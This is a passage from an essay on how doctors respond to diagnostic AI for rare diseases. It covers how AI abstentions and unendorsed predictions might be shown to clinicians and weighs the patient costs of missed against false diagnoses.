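Doctors sometimes give AI less weight than an equally accurate test. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care doctors to judge cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after seeing a test result. Some were told the result came from an AI, and others that it came from an equally accurate dipstick, the usual quick urine test. Doctors adjusted their estimates 41% less when told the result came from an AI. If the dipstick would have raised a doctor's estimate from 40% to 70%, the AI would have raised it only to about 58%. These doctors often see urinary infections and have a trusted test for them. Doctors facing a rare disease have neither advantage, which may be why RaDaR swayed doctors so much, but no trial has compared the two situations directly.

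### Showing an abstention to a doctor

A system for rare diseases will abstain on most patients. Jiang and colleagues' matching program endorsed its first diagnosis for a tenth of patients with ultra-rare diseases, and was right for 81% of them. Its first diagnosis was right for 25.6% of all the ultra-rare patients, so it was still right for about 19% of those without an endorsement. A doctor who read the missing endorsement as a "no" would discard the correct disease for about one in five of them.

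When the AI abstained in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the message stated only that the decision belonged to the clinician. A display could instead show how the abstention affects the probability of disease. For example, EchoGo Amyloidosis could show that "no classification" leaves the chance of the disease unchanged at about 2%. The matching program could show that its first diagnosis is right for about one in five patients like this one, if the hospital has checked that rate on its own patients.

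It is less clear whether the doctor should still see the answer that the system will not endorse. Jiang and colleagues would leave the ranked list visible, and nobody has tested that arrangement on doctors. Jabbour and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of when showing an answer is worth the risk. Correct predictions raised diagnostic accuracy by about 6 points, wrong ones lowered it by 10, and abstaining lowered it by 1. If q is the chance that the prediction is right, showing it is better than hiding it when

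6q − 10(1 − q) > −1

which holds when q is above about 56%. For treatment decisions, where the changes were +5, −12 and −7, the threshold is only about 29%, because abstaining did more harm there. These figures treat both kinds of error as equally bad, and they assume that an abstention affects clinicians in the same way whether the hidden answer was right or wrong. By either threshold, the program's endorsed diagnoses are worth showing, and its unendorsed ones, at 19%, would do more harm than good if doctors took them as seriously as the clinicians took the AI's scores. A visible list therefore needs to look different from a recommendation.

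In the RaDaR trial, doctors committed to a diagnosis before seeing the list, which might make them harder to mislead. Doctors in the RaDaR group still made two-thirds of their remaining errors with high confidence.

### What each kind of error costs the patient

Delayed diagnosis has well-documented harms. In the European survey, 68% of those who had received a wrong diagnosis said that it had delayed the right care, and 52% said that it had led to inappropriate care. *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 324 patients in Galicia, Spain. Those who had waited more than five years for a diagnosis were less independent in daily tasks and had a 1.75 times higher risk of heavier use of health services. The diseases themselves may explain some of this, since a disease that is hard to recognise can also be more disabling. Without a diagnosis, parents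 also cannot get accurate genetic counselling before they decide whether to have another child.

False diagnoses of a rare disease are harder to count. They can lead to needless tests and to counselling for relatives who are not at risk, but people who receive them do not appear in surveys of rare-disease patients. For example, Faye and colleagues report that 90% of patients who had a genetic test despite their doctor's reluctance turned out to have a genetic disease. Everyone in the survey had a confirmed rare disease, so the figure leaves out patients whose doctors were right to be reluctant and cannot show that doctors should have tested sooner.

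The balance between missed and false diagnoses depends on how many of the patients have the disease. When the AI abstained in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the rate of missed diagnoses among patients with a disease rose by 7 percentage points, and the rate of false diagnoses among those without it fell by 7. If the same shift occurred among 1,000 patients, 50 of whom had a disease, doctors would miss 3.5 more diagnoses and make 66.5 fewer false ones. The shift would be worthwhile unless a missed diagnosis was at least 19 times as bad as a false one. If only five of the 1,000 had the disease, a missed diagnosis would have to be at least 199 times as bad. The actual rates for a rare disease would be quite different, because doctors seldom diagnose one in patients who don't have it. But the rarer the disease, the more false diagnoses a cautious doctor avoids for each additional one missed.

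A missed diagnosis may still be worse for the individual patient than a needless referral, which usually ends with a negative test. A patient whose disease goes unrecognised may wait years for another doctor to consider it.
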